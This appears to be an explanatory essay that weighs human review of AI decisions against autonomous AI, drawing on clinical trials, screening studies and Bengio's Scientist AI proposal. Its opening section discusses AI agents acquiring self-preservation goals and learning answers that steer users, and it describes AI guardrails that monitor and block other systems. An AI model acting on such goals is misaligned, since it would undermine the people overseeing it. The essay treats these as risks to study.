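A person who keeps the final say may still be in danger from an adviser that shapes its answers to get a particular result. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design called Scientist AI to remove that danger. They argue that current training can give AI agents unintended goals, and that self-preservation is a likely one because it helps with almost any other goal. Scientist AI would instead have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. It could assist researchers, check the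 actions of other AI systems, and help build more advanced AI safely.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument for the predictor at the centre of this design. It has two main requirements:

- The training data must distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". A statement of somebody's goal then becomes evidence about that person, and not a goal for the system to imitate.
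- Training must never reward a prediction for what happens after people hear it. The system then has no incentive to learn which answers would steer its users.

The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and nothing in the training favours them. The paper specifies what data labelling must achieve but does not give a finished method.

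The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger systems that use the predictor to act. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking how to reach a goal, following the answer and feeding back the result. The machine would then in effect choose every action the user took. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes current research into extensions that can act.

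A predictor without goals can still have authority. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from another AI's action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Nobody approves each block, so the guardrail acts autonomously within limits set in advance. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. Even if the design fully succeeds, someone still has to decide which of its judgments should take effect without review.

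### Deadlines that rivals create

People who argue for speed sometimes treat a deadline as fixed even though competition created it. Suppose two firms offer the same service and both have staff check an AI's work. If one drops the check, it delivers sooner and wins customers, so the other follows. Neither firm is then ahead, and both have lost the check. Customers get faster service, but that may be worth little if they only needed an answer by the next day.

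Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope that agreement will be easier if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits. Rules can sometimes remove the reward for speed, for example by having a market execute orders in batches instead of one by one.

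One objection is that rules requiring human approval restrain only those who follow them. A hacker will not wait for a defender to approve a response, and a country may doubt that its rival is keeping a promise to slow down. Compliance is also difficult to check, because a careless approval leaves the same record as a careful one. Commercial pressure makes agreement even harder. Bengio calls the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible" (Fortune, 2026).

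### Where the positions part

These arguments and the case for removing the human differ on five questions. The answers may vary by task, even within one hospital or one car.

1. Does a person's review add accuracy? Matched comparisons can test this, provided they count the harm from each error as well as the number of errors.
2. Is the benefit the clinician's or operator's saved time? If most of that time goes on paperwork, software can save it and leave the decision alone. If it goes on the decision itself, requiring approval gives up some of the saving.
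3. Does a person fit the time budget? Both sides accept automatic action for an airbag. They can disagree about alerts that allow minutes or hours, where extra staff or a better alarm might be enough.
4. Does attention last? A reviewer may do well in a short trial and badly after a year of almost faultless recommendations, so the test has to run long enough for habits to form.
5. Who sets the deadline? No rule can give a driver more time once a crash has begun, but a regulator may be able to slow a race between firms. An attacker's deadline is harder to move, though a defender can sometimes gain time by making the system harder to damage.

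## Accuracy: does a person's review improve or worsen the AI's decisions?

Many experiments have tested whether a person's review adds accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis cited earlier, covers 106 experiments that scored a person alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI advised and the person made the final decision, so the results mostly describe advisory designs.

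### What happens on average

The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted 370 results to a common measure, Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended on which was better. The combination beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

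In one set of experiments, human review worsened the AI's decisions on one task and improved them on another, although the design was the same and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

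A person and an AI working together can do worse than the AI alone and still keep most of its advantage over the person. The people judging hotel reviews gained 14 of a possible 18 percentage points, or 78%. Across all the experiments in which the AI was stronger, the combination beat the person by 0.74 and trailed the AI by 0.54, which implies that it kept a little under 60% of the AI's advantage. That estimate is rough, because averages of this kind do not add up exactly. The experiments also varied enormously, and most asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. In the few that asked them to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (*g* = 0.19), but the difference could be due to chance.

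Most of these experiments used older, narrower AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also scored the AI alone, they again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this may reflect other features of those experiments.

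People may do badly partly because most experiments give them no chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and was never told the correct answers. Only 10 papers gave any participants that feedback. With feedback, the human and AI together scored slightly above the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), compared with slightly below without it (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

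The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, and explanations without feedback with a loss of 0.31. Perhaps an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing to someone who never learns it was wrong. No experiment in the set varied only the feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for trials that do.

If feedback is what matters, it will be easier to provide in some jobs than in others. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, and a breast-screening clinic learns whether a woman it recalled had cancer. But an emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what happened to the patient.

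### Why two good judges can make a poor pair

Even when judges have no biases, their estimates can be hard to combine. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) considers two judges who each estimate the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Both are calibrated, which means that when a judge gives an 80% chance of yes, the answer is yes 80% of the time. A fixed rule, such as averaging, then turns the two estimates into a decision.

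Peng and colleagues require only that the rule never do worse than the less accurate of the two judges. They prove that any rule that meets this requirement follows the same judge every time, except when the other judge is completely certain.

An invented example with 200 patients shows what goes wrong. A doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient is ill:

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Actually ill |
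|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90% | 80% | 72 |
| 20 | 40% | 80% | 8 |
| 80 | 80% | 90% | 72 |
| 20 | 80% | 40% | 8 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. For example, the doctor gives 100 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 80 of them are. If each calls a patient ill whenever the estimate is above 50%, each classifies 164 patients correctly.

Suppose the hospital averages the two estimates. When one estimate is 40% and the other is 80%, the average is 60%, so the hospital calls the patient ill. Only 8 of the 20 patients in each of those groups are ill. The hospital gets 160 patients right, fewer than either judge alone. Following the more confident judge gives the same result, because the judge who is 80% sure of illness is more confident than the one who is 60% sure of health.

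Calibration describes each judge's estimates separately, so it doesn't show who is usually right when they disagree. If the hospital had kept records of past disagreements, it would have found that the more doubtful judge was usually right. Calling those 40 patients healthy gives 168 correct answers, more than either judge gets alone. The same rule could fail in another hospital where the doubtful judge is usually wrong, so nobody can choose a safe rule without such records.

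The theorem applies to decisions in which every mistake counts equally, and it doesn't show how often a sensible rule will fail in practice. Always following the doctor is as safe by this standard as always following the AI, so the theorem is no reason to prefer the AI. A doctor who reads an AI's estimate doesn't follow a fixed rule, but usually has no record of past disagreements to consult.

The exception for certainty is useful. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes, as automated line calls do in tennis. Meehl's broken leg fits this exception because the forecaster knows a fact that settles the question. Being 95% sure is not enough, since the few mistakes may fall in exactly the cases where the two parties disagree.

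### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also misuse advice by treating it as new evidence when it rests on facts they already know. A doctor sees a raised white-cell count and suspects an infection. The AI, which has read the same blood test, also suggests an infection, and the doctor becomes much more confident than a single test justifies. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out when the harm from this mistake exceeds the benefit of the advice.

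In their model, a person and an AI estimate an unknown quantity from clues of equal quality. Let *h* measure how much the person's clues reveal and *a* how much the AI's reveal, and let *λ* be the fraction of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the average squared error without any clues is 1, then:

- person alone: 1 ÷ (1 + *h*)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (1 + *a*)
- person who uses the AI but ignores the overlap: 1 ÷ *T* + 2*λa* ÷ *T*², where *T* = 1 + *h* + *a*

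The last term is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when the person and the AI share no clues. Suppose the person has ten clues, which gives *h* = 1, and these include half of whatever clues the AI has. The table compares an AI with ten clues to a later version with sixteen. Lower numbers are better.

| Average squared error | AI with 10 clues | AI with 16 clues |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
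| AI alone | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Person with AI, ignoring the overlap | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Person with AI, allowing for the overlap | 0.43 | 0.375 |

With the weaker AI, the person misuses the advice but still gains from it, and the pair is more accurate than either alone. With the stronger AI, the person becomes more accurate still, but the AI has improved faster and is now more accurate alone than the pair. The AI overtakes the pair when it has about 14 clues. The person still has two clues that the stronger AI lacks, so someone who allowed for the overlap between their own clues and the AI's would be slightly more accurate than the AI alone.

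The more of the AI's clues the person already knows, the fewer clues the AI needs to do better alone. If the person knew only a quarter of them, the AI would need about 26. If the person knew more than three-quarters, the AI would do better alone as soon as it had more clues than the person. When the person knows 70% of the AI's clues, advice from an AI with fewer than eight clues makes the person less accurate than having no AI.

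Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone eventually outperforms a person using AI if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The result depends on double-counting, because in the same model a person who weighs the AI's advice correctly never does worse than the AI alone. They also argue that a stronger AI won't fix the double-counting if it draws on the same kinds of data, because the overlap stays roughly the same.

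Two independent pieces of evidence can be far stronger together than either is alone. In another of their examples, one person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, using unrelated clues. After one flag the chance of disease is 6.5%, but after both it is 83%. A doctor's review may therefore add a great deal if the doctor examines the patient, but little if the doctor only rereads the file the AI has read.

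### Doctors working with GPT-4

Experiments show how much of an AI's advantage can disappear when doctors use it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Without knowing which physicians had used the AI, graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

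Physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 18 points higher than the physicians without it. On these figures, the physicians with GPT-4 gained 2 of those 18 points, or about 11%.

That share is very uncertain, because the difference between the two groups of physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. If it were 8 points better and the AI's lead stayed at 18, the share would be 44%. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The review also notes that nobody tested the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

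The comparison isn't fully matched either. Physicians wrote their own questions to GPT-4, but when the model worked alone, the researchers gave it a prompt they had refined over several attempts. Some of the lost advantage may therefore come from what the physicians asked rather than how they treated the answers.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to fix this with a redesigned interface in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They reused the six cases and the scoring with 70 new clinicians, who pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 with detailed built-in instructions. The model produced its own analysis, listed where that analysis and the clinician's agreed and differed, and criticised each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's opinion before answering, while the other answered first and could revise after seeing it.

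Clinicians without AI averaged 75%. Those who consulted it after answering averaged 82%, and those who saw it first averaged 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different, though the researchers scored only 30 of its answers. The two groups that used AI therefore gained about 58% and 83% of its 12-point lead over unaided clinicians. These are averages and Goh and colleagues' figures are medians, so the two trials are not exactly comparable, but unaided doctors scored almost the same in both. The AI's median was slightly lower in the second trial, at 89.5%, so a better model can't explain the improvement over the first. The new interface probably explains much of it, although fewer clinicians in the second trial were new to chatbots.

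The AI-alone answers came from the sessions in which clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, so they are a sample of the advice those clinicians received. This makes the comparison unusually closely matched. The advice improved the clinicians' results by about ten points, and removing the clinicians would have added about two more.

When clinicians made their own diagnoses before consulting the AI, it tended to copy them, even though it had been instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, compared with 3% when it had not. Clinicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI, but fell in 8%.

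A third trial tested decisions about patient care, where there may be no single right answer. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians worked through five cases in which new facts arrived in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, those without it scored 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Using an ordinary chat window, the physicians with GPT-4 kept about 91% of the AI's advantage over unaided physicians.

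| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI consulted second (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI consulted first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

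The management trial's scoring may have favored physicians who used GPT-4. Graders gave credit for correct answers but took nothing off for wrong ones, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit to physicians from 6.5 points to 3.7. Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. Despite their higher scores, a separate check found severe potential harm in about the same share of answers with GPT-4 (7.7%) as without it (7.5%).

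### A stronger model on the same cases

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the diagnosis and management cases to o1-preview, a later OpenAI model. On the six diagnosis cases it scored a median of 97%, not significantly above GPT-4's 92%. On the five management cases it scored 89%, compared with earlier medians of 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians without it.

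No physician in the study used o1-preview, so the study can't show how much of the new model's advantage doctors would have kept if they had used it. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd also disputes that the 55-point lead over unaided physicians shows that the model is better. The scoring gives some reason for doubt, because a model that lists many possible actions can earn points for the good ones without losing any for the bad ones.

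Brodeur and colleagues' test on emergency cases is harder to dismiss. They gave two experienced physicians and a related model, o1, the records of 76 cases at a Boston hospital and asked for possible diagnoses at three stages of each visit. Two other physicians graded the answers and could rarely tell which came from the AI. At the first assessment, o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. At admission, when more information was available, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the physicians.

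These physicians were reading records, so they couldn't contribute much of what a doctor at the bedside could. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion, not make decisions in real time. Brodeur and colleagues say the same, and add that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgent the case is and where the patient should go next.

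In all these studies, even "AI alone" had human help. Someone had examined the patient, ordered tests and recorded the results, and for the written cases physicians had also selected and tidied the material. An AI that had to collect its own information might do worse. The scores are therefore stronger evidence for letting an AI choose a diagnosis from a good record than for removing the clinician.

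### From written cases to patients

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that doctors who correct an AI are likely to make its decisions worse. The physician Sumant Ranji's main objection, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, is that higher scores need not mean healthier patients. Hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether staff followed a guideline, and have often found that better processes did not lead to better outcomes. Ranji argues that evaluations of AI have the same flaw when they measure steps such as choosing a test or naming a diagnosis.

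Ranji's example is a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who deliver much of the country's primary care after a three-year diploma, to work with or without an AI built into the medical record. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the AI. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of those officers' patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that even a trial with more than 9,000 patients could have missed a modest benefit.

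The trial also recorded what officers did with the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious kind of alert. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases. Even if they never fully followed bad advice, they failed to fully follow good advice in more than 700 cases. The panel judged the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases.

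These records are closer to the evidence Emanuel and colleagues need than the written cases are, and they suggest that clinicians can fail to use good advice in many cases. They don't show that the AI would have done better alone, because the trial had no group of patients whom the AI treated by itself. Serious alerts are also not typical cases, partly following advice may do no harm, and an officer may have known something missing from the record.

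For the same reason, Ranji's example isn't direct evidence against autonomous AI. Giving clinicians an AI improved their paperwork without clearly benefiting patients, but an advocate of autonomy could blame the clinicians who ignored the AI. Ranji's standard is still right, and it applies equally to claims for doctors with AI and for AI alone.

### Can better interfaces keep pace?

Everett and colleagues helped doctors keep a larger share of the gain without using a better model, so at least some of the loss comes from how the advice is delivered. A radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, also found that the format of the advice had a large effect. Two common formats, a standard answer and a list of possible diagnoses, did not measurably improve physicians' accuracy compared with having no AI.

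Doctors can also gain a lot from newer models. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. A second look at the same cases may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it.

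*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), a study from outside medicine, is the best counter-example to the general pattern. It found that people using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also beat their own unaided scores on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. However, GPT-4o's large lead over a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, shrank sharply when people used the two, so part of a better model's advantage may never reach the user.

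In the management cases, going by the medians, physicians using GPT-4 kept about seven-eighths of the model's small lead. To keep the same share of o1-preview's lead, they would have to score about 82%, twice what physicians scored with GPT-4. They could reach that score by accepting nearly everything o1-preview suggests, but beating a model gets harder as it leaves fewer mistakes to correct.

An interface can help most by separating what the doctor knows from what the AI already knows. Amin and colleagues propose training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap between the two. A hospital could also record who was right in past disagreements and use the records to decide whose judgment to follow in each kind of case. Even where the AI has been right more often, the doctor could overrule it because of a decisive fact, such as an allergy nobody had entered. None of these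 medical trials tested this arrangement.

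## Capacity and access: medical care without waiting for a clinician

Reviewing an AI's decisions takes a doctor's time even when the review improves them, and many patients wait because doctors have no time to spare. Letting an AI act alone could help those patients even if it made no difference to accuracy. How much it helps depends on how much of a doctor's time the review takes and how soon the patient needs an answer.

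### Breast screening with one reader or none

Breast screening provides the clearest figures on radiologists' time, because researchers can count how often a radiologist reads an exam. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. If either sees something suspicious, the two usually confer or ask for another opinion. An AI can save work by replacing one or both readings.

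Sweden's MASAI trial, the mammography study that Topol cites, kept at least one radiologist on every exam. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each exam for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains.

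Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found under standard reading, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. They include tumours that the screening missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than the 20% margin set beforehand.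 Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups.

Spain's AITIC trial went further and left some exams without a human reader. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that researchers applied two strategies to the same 31,301 exams. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam without AI. Under the other, software scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 7 or less counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

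The AI strategy reduced readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768, and found 15.2% more cancers (228 compared with 198). It also raised the share of women recalled for further tests from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%. This exceeded the 5% increase that the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate.

A short formula shows why the two trials saved different amounts. Let *s* be the share of exams that nobody reads and *r* the share that one person reads. If two people read all the others, then:

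share of readings saved = *s* + *r* ÷ 2

If every exam has at least one reader, *s* is zero and the saving cannot exceed 50%, which is the saving when each exam has only one reader. MASAI's 44% is close to that limit and implies that roughly 88% of its exams had only one reader. AITIC could exceed the limit because nobody read 63.6% of its exams. If one radiologist had read each of those exams, AITIC would have saved only 32% of readings.

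### What happened in the unread exams

In AITIC, both the extra cancers found and the extra false alarms came from the AI's advice to radiologists, not from removing readers. The AI strategy called every low-risk exam normal, so it could not find a cancer in any of them. All 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found were therefore in exams that two radiologists had read with AI support. The additional recalls, about 220 women, also came from exams read this way.

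Germany's PRAIM study also found a gain in detection without removing anyone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compared double reading with and without AI among 463,094 women. Radiologists who used AI found 17.6% more cancers without a higher recall rate. But they chose when to use it, so the two groups of exams may have differed in other ways.

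Removing readers did cause some cancers to be missed in AITIC. Standard reading found 24 that the AI strategy did not, including 11 in exams the software had rated low risk. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a statement by the software's maker, adds that only one of the two radiologists had noticed anything in 91% of these 11 cases. On those figures, a single radiologist reading all 19,917 low-risk exams would have found about six of the 11, or one cancer for every 3,300 readings, compared with one for every 100 readings in the rest of the AI strategy.

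A clinic with too few radiologists might do more good by having them screen more women, while a clinic with enough might prefer to find those six cancers. But 11 is a minimum, because some low-risk exams may have contained cancers that neither strategy found. AITIC could not measure interval cancers for each strategy because every woman received both, whereas MASAI could because it assigned each woman to only one. The evidence on missed cancers is therefore better for reducing the number of readers to one than to none.

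Both trials measured workload in readings, not hours. Radiologists probably spend less time on an exam that looks normal than on a doubtful one, so the time saved is likely less than 44% or 64%. AITIC's count also excludes the work of examining the additional women recalled.

A trial called ScreenTrustCAD, also covered in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, came closer to a matched comparison. An AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. The trial showed that neither arrangement was worse than two radiologists by more than a set margin. The AI with one radiologist found about 6% more cancers than the AI alone, though the plausible ranges overlap.

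### Where one reader is already the norm

In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI can reduce the number of readings only if radiologists leave some exams unread.

American radiologists may also gain less from the advice. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*, describes a Johns Hopkins study that compared 24,520 exams read with AI in 2024 and 2025 to 21,630 read without it in the two years before. With AI, radiologists found 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 without it, and recalled 12.8% of women, compared with 12.3%. Either difference could be due to chance.

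Single readers may still benefit from AI despite this result. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, single readers found 13.8% more cancers when they used AI, with no significant change in recalls. The Johns Hopkins study was too small to rule out a gain of that size, and it compared different years, which is a weaker method than random assignment.

The Johns Hopkins figures also show roughly what would happen if radiologists stopped reading low-risk exams. The software rated 61.3% of the exams, about 15,000, as low risk. Radiologists recalled nearly 1,300 of those women (8.5%) and found eight of the whole group's 171 cancers among them. If nobody had read the low-risk exams, the clinics would have avoided 61% of their readings and those recalls, but would have missed the eight cancers.

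| | Two readers are normal | One reader is normal |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads every exam | Saves at most 50% of readings; MASAI saved 44% | Saves no readings |
| Nobody reads low-risk exams | AITIC saved 64% | Would have saved 61% at Johns Hopkins |

Clinics are not yet allowed to use this software in the way the second row describes. ScreenPoint Medical says American and European regulators have cleared it only as an aid to a physician reading the exam.

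### A result before the patient leaves

Autonomous AI may also help by giving a result while the patient is still in the clinic. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Early treatment often prevents this, but many people with diabetes miss the recommended eye exams. With an autonomous system, clinic staff photograph the retina and the software gives a diagnosis without a doctor's involvement.

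*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports on the ACCESS trial of 164 patients aged 8 to 21. Staff at a diabetes centre examined half of them with the AI on the spot. They referred the rest to an eye-care provider and explained why the exam mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group.

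The exam completion rate would probably have been nearly the same with a remote human reader. Patients completed the exam because the camera was in a clinic they were already visiting, and staff could have sent the photographs to a person. Wolf and colleagues considered comparing the AI with remote reading, but chose referral as the comparison because it was the standard of care. They note that remote reading services vary widely in quality, and they call for a direct comparison.

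The trial's second result is harder to interpret. Of the 25 patients the AI flagged, 16 (64%) went on to see an eye-care provider. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but those 22% are the same 18 patients who completed a first exam. None of them had eye disease, so nobody in the referral group had an abnormal result to act on, and the trial can't show whether patients respond better to a result from an AI.

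Many of the flagged patients didn't need the second appointment. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs put the AI's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 flagged patients had no disease. A person could have checked those 25 exams without looking at the other 56. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which specialists review only the exams that the AI flags or cannot grade. Together, the AI and the specialists correctly clear 98.2% of healthy patients.

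Rwanda's RAIDERS trial tested the effect of a faster answer more directly. It screened 827 people with diabetes, and the 275 whom the AI flagged either heard the result immediately or waited for advice until a person had graded the images. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% attended the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*).

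RAIDERS changed both who graded the images and how long patients waited for the result. Wolf and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same trial, put the wait at three to five days. Most of the benefit plausibly comes from hearing the result in person on the same day, in which case a human who graded the images during the visit might do as well. A trial in northern Tanzania with 2,364 participants has a similar design and the same problem, since its AI group gets immediate results and counselling in person while the other group gets a phone call later.

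The result has to arrive while the patient is still willing to wait. A trained reader needs only minutes to read the photographs, so a person on call could do it if somebody paid for one. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates of 3.7 ophthalmologists per million people in low-income countries and 76.2 in high-income ones. At the lower figure, a country of ten million would have 37 ophthalmologists to do all its eye surgery and treatment. It would have to train other staff to read photographs or accept the AI's answer without human review.

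Even a slower answer may be fast enough. Ansari and colleagues describe a study by Dow and colleagues in which patients were far more likely to see an ophthalmologist after AI screening than after human screening, although the AI service took up to 48 hours to deliver a result. The review's figures are inconsistent, because it gives follow-up rates of 69% and 12% but describes the first as about three times the second. If 48 hours is fast enough, human readers could meet that deadline with ordinary staffing.

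Another option is to let the AI answer first and have a person check afterwards. Zhang and colleagues report on a national programme at nine primary-care sites, where the AI issued referrals in real time and retina specialists also read the images as a safeguard. Patients do not have to wait, and a specialist can cancel an unnecessary appointment. But the programme saves no specialist time, so it speeds up referrals without increasing capacity.

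### Freeing the specialist

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that measured capacity at an eye clinic in Bangladesh, where more patients arrive than the three specialists can see. On 51 randomly chosen days, eligible patients with diabetes could go home without seeing a specialist if the AI cleared them. On the other 54 days, specialists saw everyone. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour on AI days and 1.14 on the others, a 40% gain.

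According to the trial's raw counts, the specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour on both kinds of day. The whole gain came from the AI sending 331 patients home, which let other patients take their places. Part of the gain would have disappeared if a specialist had needed to approve each decision to send a patient home.

The clinic needed to free up specialists' time, but that did not necessarily require removing every person. Productivity was measured per specialist hour, so a remote grader who cleared the same patients would have raised it just as much. Only about ten patients a day took the AI exam, so one grader could have served several such clinics. Abramoff and colleagues object that remote services deliver results after the patient has left, and that only about 30% of patients then complete their care. That objection doesn't apply to a grader who replies during the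 visit.

The AI caught 93.9% of the patients who human graders judged to need a specialist and cleared 84.0% of those they judged did not. The trial took place in one clinic, and both this paper and the ACCESS paper list Digital Diagnostics, the AI's developer, among their authors' affiliations.

Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2023 insulin trial in which patients using a voice-based AI reached the right dose weeks sooner than those under standard care. A person could easily make these dose changes in time, because they can wait until the end of the day, unlike an automatic pump's adjustments. The obstacle is the staff time that frequent contact takes. A nurse who spent five minutes a day on a patient for 15 days, the median time to reach the right dose with the AI, would spend 75 minutes, which some clinics could spare and others could not.

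### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether an AI can renew prescriptions alone. The state's regulatory relief programme lets companies try products that existing law might not permit. Doctronic, a health technology company, started its pilot in January 2026. According to Medical Economics (2026), a chatbot asks the patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and checks for interactions and warning signs. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy if it finds no problem and refers the patient to a clinician if it is uncertain.

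The AI works within limits that people set in advance. It can renew a clinician's existing prescription for any of about 190 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot change a treatment or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

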